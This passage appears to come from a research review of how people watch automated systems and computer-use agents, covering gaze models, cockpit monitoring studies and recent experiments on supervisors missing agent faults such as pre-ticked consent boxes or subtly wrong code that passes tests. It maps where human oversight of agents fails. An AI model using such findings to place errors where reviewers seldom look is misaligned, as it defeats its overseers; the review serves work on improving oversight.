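DeepGaze II outperformed the meaning maps, which did not differ significantly from AWS. ICF has the same trainable part as DeepGaze II but uses simple brightness and contrast, so training on gaze can't by itself explain DeepGaze II's lead. The richer features in DeepGaze II, which come from a network trained to recognise objects, seem to matter.

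Pedziwiatr and colleagues then changed the meaning of one spot in each scene by swapping a single object, such as a hairbrush by a bathroom sink for a shoe. People looked more at the spot when the object was out of place, but neither DeepGaze II nor the meaning maps predicted any increase. The raters had seen only isolated patches, so they couldn't tell that the shoe was in a bathroom. However, *Object-context inconsistencies affect gaze behavior differently than predicted by contextualized meaning maps* (2021), by the same team, found that raters who could see the whole scene rated the out-of-place objects as slightly less meaningful on average, so the maps still didn't predict the increase.

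The Davis group responded with a different test in *Meaning maps detect the removal of local semantic scene content* (Hayes and Henderson, 2022). They warped one patch in each of 40 photographs until it was unrecognisable, using a method designed to preserve its basic visual properties. Meaning-map values at the warped patch fell by about 1.5 standard deviations, while values from three deep saliency models, including DeepGaze II, rose by 0.2 to 0.35.

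This is good evidence that meaning maps measure something that the deep models don't. But Hayes and Henderson collected only ratings of the warped scenes, not eye movements, so it isn't evidence that what the maps measure guides gaze. A strange smear in the middle of a kitchen might well attract people's eyes, in which case the saliency models' higher predictions would be correct. Pedziwiatr's team had argued in an earlier reply to the Davis group, *There is no evidence that meaning maps capture semantic information relevant to gaze guidance* (2021), that meaning maps predict gaze no better than a model with no access to meaning, and the results from the warped patches don't overturn that argument.

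Both groups accept that simple contrast explains gaze poorly and that people's understanding of a scene affects where they look. A deep saliency model predicts gaze more accurately than a meaning map and needs no raters. But it will miss effects that depend on how an object relates to its surroundings, and many agent errors depend on such relationships. For example, two packs of bin bags in the cart look normal unless the viewer knows that the user asked for one.

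All of these experiments used photographs of scenes, so their results may not fully apply to small print. People can make out a shoe well away from the centre of gaze but can't read a small grey label there, so the label's meaning probably can't draw their eyes. If the shop replaced "Email me a receipt" with "Share my details with our partners" in the same type, people would be about as likely as before to look at the line for the first time. The new meaning could affect only what they did after that first look.

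### Searching for a fault nobody has described

Search experiments nearly always tell people what to look for. In *EEGAZE*, Sharma, Orazgaliyev and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze and brain activity of 36 people over 5,040 searches. Half the scenes were computer desktops with 50 to 97 icons, and half were cluttered workshops. Before each search, the person saw a picture of the target icon or tool for five seconds. In *COCO-Search18*, a collection of gaze recordings on photographs, half the images didn't contain the target, but people still had a target to look for.

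A reviewer often doesn't know what the fault will look like. It could be a ticked box, a wrong date, an extra item or a message sent to the wrong person, and these have no colour, shape or usual location in common. The scanning stage of a search depends on knowing the target's features, so it is unclear what would guide a reviewer's eyes after the first guess. They might look at whatever stands out, or check only the two or three things they care about.

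Some research studies where people look during a general task instead of a search for a specific target. Yuan and Li describe a model by Zheng and colleagues that predicts where people look on webpages during five activities, including shopping and filling in forms. These activities are closer to what the user at the checkout is doing. But shoppers are trying to buy something rather than catch an error, and Yuan and Li doubt the model would transfer to other tasks.

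None of these datasets records people checking a screen for an unspecified fault. A designer could partly predict where such reviewers would look by listing likely faults and running a search model for each, but the prediction would cover only the listed faults.

The closest human evidence comes from security cameras. In *Task relevance predicts gaze in videos of real moving scenes*, people watched four screens of real footage for suspicious events, without knowing what form an event would take, and moved a joystick to show how suspicious things seemed. When several areas competed for attention, people looked more at those they reported as more suspicious. It isn't certain that suspicion directed their gaze, since people may also grow suspicious of whatever they happen to be watching. If it did, reviewers will be best at catching faults that look wrong at a glance, and will have no reason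 to look at an ordinary grey tick box on a checkout page.

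## How people divide attention when they monitor automation

The gaze studies so far mostly used still images. In watch mode, the cursor moves, the text panel grows and the page changes, so the reviewer has to keep choosing which part of the screen to look at while the other parts go unwatched. Researchers have studied this choice since the 1950s, mostly with dials and aircraft cockpits.

### How often people check a dial

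In the 1960s, John Senders asked five students to watch four dials whose pointers moved unpredictably, and to press a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The dials differed in bandwidth, the highest frequency in the pointer's movement, so some pointers swung quickly and others drifted. According to a theorem in signal processing, reconstructing a signal of bandwidth *W* requires at least 2*W* samples a second. Senders thought people might look at dials the same way. The students' glances per second rose almost linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44, close to the theorem's minimum of 2.

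Senders's later experiments, with six dials, gave a much flatter line:

glances per second = 0.18 + 0.61 × *W*

By this formula, people looked at the slowest dial (0.03 Hz) about once every five seconds and the fastest (0.48 Hz) about once every two seconds. The theorem requires one look every 17 seconds for the slowest and one every second for the fastest. People therefore checked the slow dials more often than necessary and the fast ones less often. Senders suggested that people forgot where the slow pointers had been. They may have read each pointer's speed as well as its position, which halves the number of looks the theorem requires.

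Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. They got nearly the same line, even though their participants practiced for only 20 seconds, on a single dial, and Senders's trained for at least ten hours. Eisma and colleagues could also compare gaze with what each pointer was doing at that moment, which Senders's equipment didn't allow. Participants were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away.

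The position of the dials also affected how often people looked at them. People glanced at the fastest dial more than four times as often as the slowest when the fast dials were in the middle of the display, but only 1.7 times as often when the fast dials were towards the corners.

Participants caught 31% of the crossings on the slowest dial and at least 46% on each of the others. This suggests that people miss more on displays that seldom change, but some of the gap may come from the scoring. A key press counted only within half a second of the crossing, and it is hard to tell exactly when a slow pointer passes a line.

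*Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) tested whether people with so little practice could tell which dials were fast by noticing movement in the corner of the eye. In half the trials, the 33 students could see only a circle around the point they were looking at, slightly larger than one dial. In those trials, the slope of the line fell from 0.47 to about 0.10, and the share of crossings they caught fell from 47% to 31%. Much of what Senders had attributed to learned expectations was apparently a response to movement. But each trial lasted only a minute, so the students had little time to learn, and even with the restricted view they looked somewhat more at the faster dials as a trial went on.

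On an agent's screen, the cursor and the newest line in the text panel attract the eye by moving. The ticked box at the checkout doesn't change, so its bandwidth is zero. The formula still predicts a glance at it every five or six seconds, but that figure comes from people who were told to watch every dial, and the user hasn't been told to watch the edge of the page.

### The SEEV model

Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed a model called SEEV, which combines movement and contrast with what the viewer expects and cares about. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its usual form, the chance that someone looks next at area *A* is proportional to a score:

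score(*A*) = *s*·S − *ef*·EF + *ex*·EX + *v*·V

The capital letters are the four factors, and the small letters are their weights. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, measure each factor as follows. Salience (S) is how much the area stands out, which they calculate much as the early saliency models do. Effort (EF) grows with the distance the eyes must travel to reach the area. Expectancy (EX) is how often the viewer expects something new in the area, which is Senders's bandwidth. Value (V) is the priority of the task the area serves, multiplied by the area's relevance to that task.

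The theory doesn't fix the weights, so a modeller can set them all to one or adjust them until the predictions match recorded gaze. The modeller also has to use judgement in scoring expectancy and value. In their cockpit model, Wickens and colleagues scored the main attitude instrument 0.7 out of 1 on both and the view outside 0.3 on both, because these settings reproduced how pilots had divided their gaze in earlier simulator studies.

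Here is how the model might apply to the checkout screen while the user is looking at the cursor. The scores are invented, and every weight is one.

| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the cursor | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 57% |
| Plan panel | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 36% |
| Page margin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7% |

The margin, which contains the ticked box, comes last mainly because the user expects nothing to happen there. If the company told users that consent settings matter, the margin's value might rise from 1 to 3 and its share of attention to 19%. A bright outline that raised the margin's salience by the same amount would have the same effect in the formula, but only the company's instruction gives the user a reason to read the label.

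The order of the areas is more trustworthy than the shares. If the modeller had scored expectancy from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3, the same judgements would have given the margin 12% instead of 7%. The factors also overlap. Eisma and colleagues point out that a fast-moving dial is more salient, and that people may assume it is more important. The model probably double-counts the cursor in the same way.

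SEEV has nevertheless worked well in cockpits. According to Wickens and colleagues, it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how long pilots looked at different areas in three studies of light aircraft, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. The model suits cockpits because they have a few fixed areas and pilots know what each one is for.

### Predicting what people miss

SEEV predicts where people look, but a company that makes agents also needs to know whether a reviewer will notice a particular event. N-SEEV (N for "noticing") estimates this by simulation. A simulated eye moves around the display, making two fixations a second and choosing areas by their SEEV scores. The program then adds an event, such as a warning light, with its own salience, expectancy and value. How soon the eye reaches the event depends on those values and on how far away the eye is. If the eye doesn't reach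 the event within 7.5 seconds, the program records a miss. Repeating the simulation 1,000 times gives a miss rate.

Wickens and colleagues compared these predictions with the results of 25 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators met something unexpected, such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 32% of the events on average. The rates for the comparisons that the researchers used to test the model were:

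| Unexpected event | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Outside the window, first surprise of the experiment | 50% |
| Outside the window, after an earlier surprise | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit, after an earlier surprise | 41% |
| Outside, first surprise, with a "highway in the sky" display | 55% |
| Outside, first surprise, without that display | 33% |

A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned route on a cockpit screen as a path to fly along. It is useful and compelling, but pilots who had one missed more of what was happening outside. Wickens and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunneling, in which attention narrows to one area at the expense of the rest. The next section covers whether this also happens to people supervising agents.

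The predicted and actual miss rates had a correlation of 0.73 across six conditions. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the actual rate, and four were within seven. That is encouraging, but with only six conditions, a model with no predictive value would produce a correlation that strong about one time in ten.

The model's largest error is also the most worrying for agent review. Pilots missed a first surprise outside the window more often than a later one, by 27 percentage points, while the model predicted a difference of only about 10. Wickens and colleagues suggest that more of the first-surprise studies used the highway display, which would inflate the difference. They also suggest that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, because the pilot hasn't yet realised that anything can go wrong. A user whose agent has never made a visible mistake is in the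 same position.

Wickens and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. None of the events were real emergencies, and the studies they grouped differed in ways the model's settings couldn't capture. They picked the comparisons partly because the model could represent them. Their only firm basis for the 7.5-second cut-off was its fit to the data. In watch mode, a more natural cut-off would be the moment the agent's next action changes the page, which could come much sooner.

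### Twenty pilots and a mode display

The flight mode annunciator in an airliner is similar to an agent's status line. It is a strip on the main flight display that shows which modes the autopilot and automatic throttle are in. The automation can change modes without any action from the pilot, and a pilot who misses the change may expect the aircraft to do something it won't.

In 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study of how well pilots keep track of these modes. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, made an hour-long simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. An experimenter played the second pilot. At three points in the flight, the researchers made the strip show a mode that was wrong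 for the situation.

Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reports that pilots spent 31% of the time looking at the main flight display, 25% at the map display, and 2.5%, or about a minute and a half per hour, at the mode strip. Their glances at the mode strip were also shorter than those at the instruments around it (0.4 seconds against 0.6). They preferred to watch what the aircraft was doing, such as its speed and altitude, rather than which mode the automation was in.

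On each of the three occasions when the strip showed a wrong mode, between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at it, but only one pilot, on one occasion, noticed that anything was wrong. In the terms Kundel and Nodine used for radiologists, the eight to ten pilots who didn't look each time made search errors, and those who looked but saw nothing wrong made recognition or decision errors. A perfect prediction of where the pilots would look would therefore have explained less than half of the failures in this test.

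The test was hard, though, because the false modes didn't affect how the aircraft flew, so a pilot who checked them against speed and altitude would have found nothing wrong. Real mode changes do affect the flight, but Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded that pilots often missed those too, or didn't think about them enough to understand what the aircraft would do next.

Other studies in Sarter's review support the finding that pilots often leave mode changes unchecked, although the studies differ a good deal in how much pilots looked. Björklund and colleagues recorded 418 mode changes over twelve simulated flights, and pilots never looked to verify about 40% of them. Whether the pilot or the automation had triggered the change made no significant difference. Dill and Young found much more attention to the strip, with at least one of the two pilots looking at it for about 12% of the flight.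 When Diez and colleagues interrupted five pilots, the pilots remembered their speed and altitude well, but they could often say only that some mode was on, not which one.

An agent's text panel resembles the mode strip, since both describe what the automation is doing, and the live page resembles the speed and altitude readings. If reviewers behaved like pilots, they would neglect the panel and watch the page, so they would at least be looking at the side of the screen with the ticked box. But a pilot can read an altitude at a glance, while a reviewer has to read and interpret a page that may be new to them. Reading the panel is easier, and the participant in the Magentic-UI study who believed the log about three items in the cart seems to have relied on it instead of checking the page.

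*Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes a more recent experiment that comes closer to the reviewer's job of catching someone else's mistakes. In it, 19 first officers monitored a captain who was secretly working with the researchers and made scripted errors, such as asking for a wing-flap setting while the aircraft was still too fast for it. Pilots who caught the problems tended to shift their gaze toward the display relevant to each problem, while unsuccessful pilots showed no clear shift. This pattern is only suggestive, because the group was small and the researchers had made no predictions about gaze in these tests. It is also unclear whether looking at the right display helped pilots notice a problem or whether they looked there because they already suspected one.

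Zaal and colleagues also measured neglect latency, the time between looking away from an area and looking back. This would be useful for watch mode because a reviewer could spend 20% of a session looking at the live page and still miss a whole checkout step if they looked only before and after it.

### Complacency, or a sensible use of time?

People who trust an automated system tend to check it less, which researchers call automation complacency. *Effects of the automation level on gaze behavior*, a simulator study of airline pilots, lists it among the risks of heavy automation because it can lead to poor monitoring of the instruments. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people watch an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. Participants missed more of the system's failures when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied. The problem largely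 went away when monitoring was their only task, which suggests that complacency depends partly on what else people need to look at.

The term "complacency" can be applied too broadly. AeroSafety World (2010) uses "distraction complacency" for pilots who fail to notice the autopilot's mode after reprogramming the flight computer or dealing with an interruption, though these pilots may not be overtrusting the automation.

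Neville Moray, who studied how people monitor machines, raised a more basic objection. A missed failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent, because even an ideal monitor can look at only one thing at a time and will sometimes be looking elsewhere. To show complacency, researchers need to know how often the person should have checked, then show that they checked less often. An early model by Jaime Carbonell, summarised by Eisma and colleagues, gives one way to work out how often to check. In this model, the risk of leaving an instrument unchecked combines the chance that it has gone past its limit, which grows with the time since the last look, and how serious that would be. The best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk.

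A simple calculation shows how far a reliable agent should change someone's habits. Suppose that each check costs *c*, that a fault appears on a fraction *f* of the agent's steps, and that an undetected fault costs *h* for every further step. Someone who checks every *T* steps pays *c*/*T* per step for checking. When faults are rare, they also pay about *fhT*/2 per step for faults, since a fault waits half an interval on average before they find it. The total is lowest when

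*T* = √(2*c* / *fh*)

With *c* = 1 and *h* = 2, someone should check every 10 steps if one step in 100 goes wrong, and every 100 steps if one in 10,000 does. An agent that is a hundred times more reliable therefore needs a tenth as many checks. As reviewers come to trust an agent, they should check it less often, but the rate of checks should fall more slowly than the rate of faults.

The calculation assumes that a late check still helps, which isn't true at the checkout. Once the order has gone through with the box ticked, the shop has the customer's permission and may already have passed on their details. For actions like this, when the reviewer checks matters far more than how often they check on average. A reviewer can sensibly relax during the product search but needs to be attentive again just before the agent places the order.

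The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows the fault rate. A user who has watched 100 orders go through without a fault can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. Even that assumes they would have seen the faults, which is doubtful if the faults were in places they never looked. Their trust may be a reasonable response to what they saw and still be far too high. (Rarity also makes people worse at finding faults when they do search, as a later section explains.)

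### SEEV or a saliency map?

SEEV is a better starting point for watch mode than a free-viewing saliency map, which doesn't account for the reviewer's task. With SEEV, a modeller can compare the text panel with the page, account for the distance between them, and make different predictions for a user who cares only about the price and one who cares about privacy. SEEV also accounts for the reviewer's experience that nothing ever happens in the margin, and for how movement draws attention if the modeller includes movement in the salience scores.

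The model is much less useful for finding a neglected region that nobody has thought of. The modeller has to divide the screen into areas and score each one, so the ticked box will appear in the results only if someone already thought to list it. A saliency model covers every point on the page. Pilots also work with the same instruments for years, while an agent may open a page that neither it nor the user has seen before. Expectancy then has to come from general habits, such as looking for buttons at the end of a form, and nobody has bandwidth figures for those habits.

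SEEV's salience term already comes from a saliency model, so a company could combine the two methods by using a modern saliency model to score the regions of each new page and SEEV to estimate how much time the reviewer will spend looking at the page. Steelman, McCarley and colleagues (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, recommend models of this kind for narrowing down possible layouts. A company could reasonably use them to reject a review window that puts the plan panel far from the live page, but it would still need to test the remaining designs on people.

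SEEV applies less well to approval prompts and finished records. A reviewer answering a prompt is reading and searching more than dividing attention between moving displays. When a reviewer checks a finished record, effort probably matters most, because each screenshot may take a click to open.

Eisma, Bakay and de Winter list studies that apply SEEV or related ideas to driving, flying, health care and work with robotic automation. None of those fields involves a person reviewing a computer-use agent, so SEEV's good results in cockpits justify trying it for that task but not yet relying on it. Researchers could test it directly and fairly simply by recording reviewers' gaze in watch mode and checking whether SEEV or a saliency map better predicts how long they look at each area and which planted faults they miss.

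## What people notice and miss when they supervise an agent

Pilots given a path to follow on a highway-in-the-sky display missed more of what was happening outside the window. People who supervise a computer-use agent also have a path to follow, because the cursor moves from one step to the next while a text panel describes where it is going. At least four experiments since 2025 bear on what these people miss.

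### Sixteen manipulative pages

Tang and colleagues tested 16 dark patterns on their sample sites. These included the pre-selected consent setting, an extra item added to the cart unasked, a confusingly worded consent line and an optional registration form that looked compulsory. The researchers defined in advance what counted as avoiding each one, such as unticking the box or continuing without registering.

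Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising Operator. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the tasks, but their table of results shows an improvement in only ten. Supervisors did worse in two, and in the other four everyone avoided the pattern with or without the agent. These are some of the results, along with what Operator did in earlier tests when nobody was supervising it:

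| Dark pattern | People alone | People supervising | Operator unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item in the cart | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
| False signs of what other people chose | 100% | 91% | Avoided it |
| Pre-selected consent | 33% | 80% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded consent | 45% | 82% | Stopped to ask |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% | Stopped to ask |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% | Stopped to ask |
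| Registration that looked compulsory | 40% | 25% | Stopped to ask |

Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so the lower score on registration may reflect only one or two of them.

In the unsupervised tests, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, supervisors could have scored well on those 11 just by approving everything. They avoided 98% of them on average, against 90% for people working alone. The other five are a better test of supervision because Operator left the decision to the user. People avoided 33% of those patterns when working alone and 54% when supervising, so supervisors still fell for nearly half.

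Some of the improvement came from supervisors stopping early. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. Supervisors often skipped when Operator did something they didn't expect, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. A supervisor who skipped for this reason was scored as having avoided the dark pattern, whether or not they had seen it.

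That is a reasonable strategy, since people don't have to understand a trick to escape it. But stopping had no downside for the participants. At home, a user who stops an order doesn't get the bin bags, so people would presumably put up with more oddities first. The strategy also depends on the agent doing something odd. An agent that scrolls through the terms and then leaves the box ticked gives the user no reason to stop.

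### Following the agent's path

After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything manipulative. They answered "no" 59% of the time when working alone and 66% of the time when supervising an agent. Tang and colleagues attribute the rise to attentional tunneling, meaning that participants focused narrowly on whatever the agent was doing.

The percentages are weak evidence for this. If everyone answered after all eight tasks in each condition, the difference is about 12 answers out of 176. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in six. People who skipped a recording early also had less time to notice anything.

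The interviews are more convincing. Four participants said they missed emotional wording or scarcity claims about other products because they looked only at the product the agent picked. A fifth said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." One of the four accepted the agent's choice of bin bags and realised only when they returned to the site that the bags might be too small.

Tunneling didn't always do harm. Supervisors avoided the scarcity and emotional patterns every time, whereas people working alone occasionally gave in. Someone who never sees a false claim that only two packs are left can't feel hurried by it. A ticked consent box, however, takes effect unless somebody notices it. Supervising an agent may therefore protect people from dark patterns that have to be seen to work, but expose them to those that work when overlooked. The high score on pre-selected consent seems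 to contradict this, but Operator had stopped to ask about that pattern when unsupervised.

Some supervisors relied on the agent's plan instead of switching between it and the live page. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent made its choices. One assumed the agent had bought the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues argue that interpreting the agent left people with less attention for the page. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

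Showing more of the agent's reasoning would reduce guessing only if people read it. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip an agent's reasoning or give up on it because it takes too long or there is too much of it. How closely they watched depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had.

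The evidence for tunneling in this experiment comes only from observation and from what people said afterwards. The researchers ran the sessions over Zoom without an eye tracker, so they couldn't measure where the supervisors were looking. Participants could also pause the recordings, which made their job easier than watching a live agent. The agents are also old. Besides Operator, the unsupervised tests used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A newer agent might untick the box without asking, or work too fast for anyone to follow. The findings about human habits will probably stay accurate for longer than the agents' scores.

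The participants were at least watching the agent, because that was their task. *Sidekick* (2026), based on interviews with 15 users of AI tools and three experts on computer-use agents, distinguishes agents that people watch in the foreground from agents they leave running in the background while doing something else. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues about scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Experiments in which people have nothing else to do probably underestimate how much people miss when they use agents at home.

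### Fewer problems, or better catching?

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, a supervised agent could avoid a dark pattern because it behaved well or because the person stepped in, and the scores don't separate the two. A study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, separates these explanations. The two teams share several researchers. The 2026 study compared four oversight strategies with 48 people who worked with an agent on live web pages. The strategies differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved.

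The choice of strategy affected how often people faced a problematic action more reliably than how often they corrected one. The agent took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies didn't improve as much at intervening once such an action was visible.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an agent mishandles the consent box in 20 of every 100 orders and the user catches half of those, so ten orders go through with the box ticked. The user and agent then agree on a plan that includes refusing optional consents. The agent now mishandles the box in eight of every 100 orders, the user again catches half, and four go through. The whole improvement came from the plan. The user is no better at spotting the box, so the gain will disappear when a page contains a problem the plan doesn't cover.

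The result for correction may be weaker partly because researchers had fewer cases to measure. People can correct only the problems they meet, and a strategy that prevents problems leaves fewer to correct. In the example, there would be 20 problems to correct without the plan and only eight with it. Chen and colleagues' finding is therefore only weak evidence that planning doesn't make people better at catching problems.

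People's accounts of their sessions suggest that correction was hard because they had to recognise, while the agent was working, that a moment called for their judgement. Having the controls to step in was not enough. At the checkout, the user has a stop button and the box is visible, but the page looks like a form that the agent is filling in correctly. Making the stop button more prominent would not help a user who sees no reason to press it.

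Participants rated no strategy best on every measure. Their trust in the agent differed most clearly between situations, so a company that chose the strategy users said they preferred might not get the one that prevents the most problems.

Supervision can still be useful. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three other systems in which people and agents working together outperformed agents alone. But a good team result doesn't show that the person can spot the agent's mistakes.

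### When the agent gives its reasons

If supervisors are distracted by guessing what the agent is doing, a short explanation beside each action might free them to check the page. *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment that comes close to testing this. The researchers built a mock shop with a chat assistant and analysed recordings of 72 people, who each did three shopping tasks lasting two to four minutes.

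In some tasks, the assistant only recommended a product and, where relevant, a coupon or delivery option, and the person did the clicking. In others, it put the product in the cart, chose the other options and went on to the order review. The person could undo any of these steps. Half the participants saw only statements of what the assistant recommended or did. The rest also saw a preview of its actions and a brief reason, such as the price or the delivery time.

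People looked at the chat more when the assistant gave previews and reasons. When the assistant only made recommendations, the chat's share of their gaze rose by about five percentage points, or 4.7 seconds per task. The rise was larger when the assistant acted, which is when checking matters most.

When the assistant acted, people with previews switched between the chat and the shop's controls about 30% less often than people who saw bare statements. The researchers had expected them to switch more often, to compare the two. People with previews also looked at the updated cart or controls a third of a second sooner after each action. The researchers interpret the combination as more efficient checking.

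Users may be right about the things the assistant mentioned. Someone who has just read that a pack of 50 bin bags is going into the cart can confirm it at a glance. But that preview gives them no reason to look at anything else on the page. If the assistant's message leaves out the consent box, a user could check every item in the message against the page and still miss the box. Looking at the chat for more of the session also leaves less time for the rest of the screen.

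The faster first look is weak evidence that people were checking. The timer stopped when the person's gaze reached any part of the area containing the cart and controls, so a glance at the button for the next step counted as much as a careful look at the delivery charge.

The researchers didn't plant any faults, so they couldn't test whether previews helped people catch one. Participants reversed the assistant's choices about as often with previews as without. Someone who reversed a choice might have spotted a mistake, but they might equally have preferred another brand.

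Previews and reasons also raised people's trust in the assistant when it acted for them, by 1.5 points on what the paper describes as a five-point scale. The ratings may be unreliable, because the paper also reports that one group rated how transparent the assistant seemed at an average of 5.18, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 5. If the trust result holds, people trusted the assistant more, but there was no sign that they had become better at catching its mistakes.

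People also seemed to look at the chat for different reasons. Among people with previews, those who looked at the chat more while the assistant acted tended to trust it more. Among people with bare statements, the relationship leaned toward less trust. The first group may have been reading for reassurance and the second checking on something they doubted, although the researchers present this only as a description of the data. A company that measured only total attention to its text panel couldn't tell whether that attention reflected trust or doubt.

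### Defects that pass every check

Someone supervising a shopping agent checks mostly by looking. Programmers can also run an agent's work and see what happens, which leaves a record of how they checked it. Dissanayake and colleagues used such records to find out where checking fails.

Each of the 36 participants asked a coding agent to write six short functions. Two were correct. Two had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. The other two had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

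They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they hadn't.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. The researchers went through all the silent defects in this way and recorded how far each participant's checking got. The 43 misses break down as follows:

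| How far the checking got | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Only the compulsory automatic check | 6 |
| General checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| A check for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| Evidence of the defect, which the person didn't recognise | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it properly | 4 |

Most people who missed a defect had done some checking, but about four in five never produced evidence that could have exposed it. One participant said of the automatic check and the test cases, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Others asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, which can work only if the person understands what the tests leave out.

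The same thing can easily happen at the checkout. A user might check the total, the delivery address and the number of packs, but none of these checks could reveal the ticked box. Counting checks, or clicks on a "review" button, would still make this user look careful.

The comparison with missed items on a screen is limited, because the faulty line of code was in the editor throughout. Some of the people who never ran a revealing test may have looked at that line, in which case their misses would be recognition or decision errors rather than search errors.

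**Signs of a good check.** Confidence, like the gaze measures, was a poor indicator of whether someone had caught a defect. Time on task was a better one. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking.

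But people must have spent some of the extra five minutes fixing the defect after they had found it. An interface that simply made people wait five minutes before approving might help very little.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful than asking how confident they were. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher (out of 5) for the one they fixed. The ratings were informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings, since a high score meant little from someone who always gave high scores.

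Programming skill seemed to help as well. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them. For someone supervising a purchase, the equivalent skill may be knowing how shops word their consent lines, which they wouldn't learn from using a shopping agent.

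Each participant received the three kinds of code in one of six orders, and the order appeared to matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully and that a single success may be enough to undo the effect.

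The drop to 9% would be an important finding for watch mode, where visible failures are occasional and successes are frequent, but the evidence is fragile because only six people had a correct task between the visible failure and the silent defect. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if their alertness had merely worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Task difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap, which remained after the researchers adjusted for it, but the gap could still be partly chance.

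The reported counts also differ slightly. The researchers report that participants fixed 14 of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure (40%), but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive but not conclusive.

More data support the finding that participants improved over the session. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They had fixed 28% of the silent defects in those tasks, and they fixed 51% in the second half. They were no more likely to do extra checks (about nine in ten did so in each half), but they recognised far more of the defects, and their checks appeared to be better aimed. One participant said that failing a task that had seemed to go well made them suspect traps in the later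 ones. Practice probably accounts for some of the gain, but everyone saw their results, so there was no comparison group to separate the effect of practice from that of feedback. Average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

The share of silent defects that people fixed also ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The overall rate of 39% (28 of 71) therefore reflects these particular defects more than programmers in general, and designers shouldn't take it as the rate at which people catch an agent's mistakes.

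### Gaze on a live agent's screen

Nobody seems to have published a study that mapped where people looked while supervising a live computer-use agent and recorded whether they caught a planted fault. Tang and colleagues planted faults but didn't track eye movements. The shopping experiment did track them, but without planted faults. Dissanayake and colleagues did both but didn't analyse which lines of code people looked at.

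The closest evidence comes from people monitoring robots. *Attune* (2026) includes maps of where individual participants looked on a screen with six video views. Twelve participants ranked what had made them shift their gaze. The robots' behavior came first with 28 points, followed by how things looked (24) and the task (20). This fits the view that a saliency model alone would predict a supervisor's gaze poorly, but the gap between behavior and appearance is small. Some participants also doubted their own explanations, because they already knew how the clip ended.

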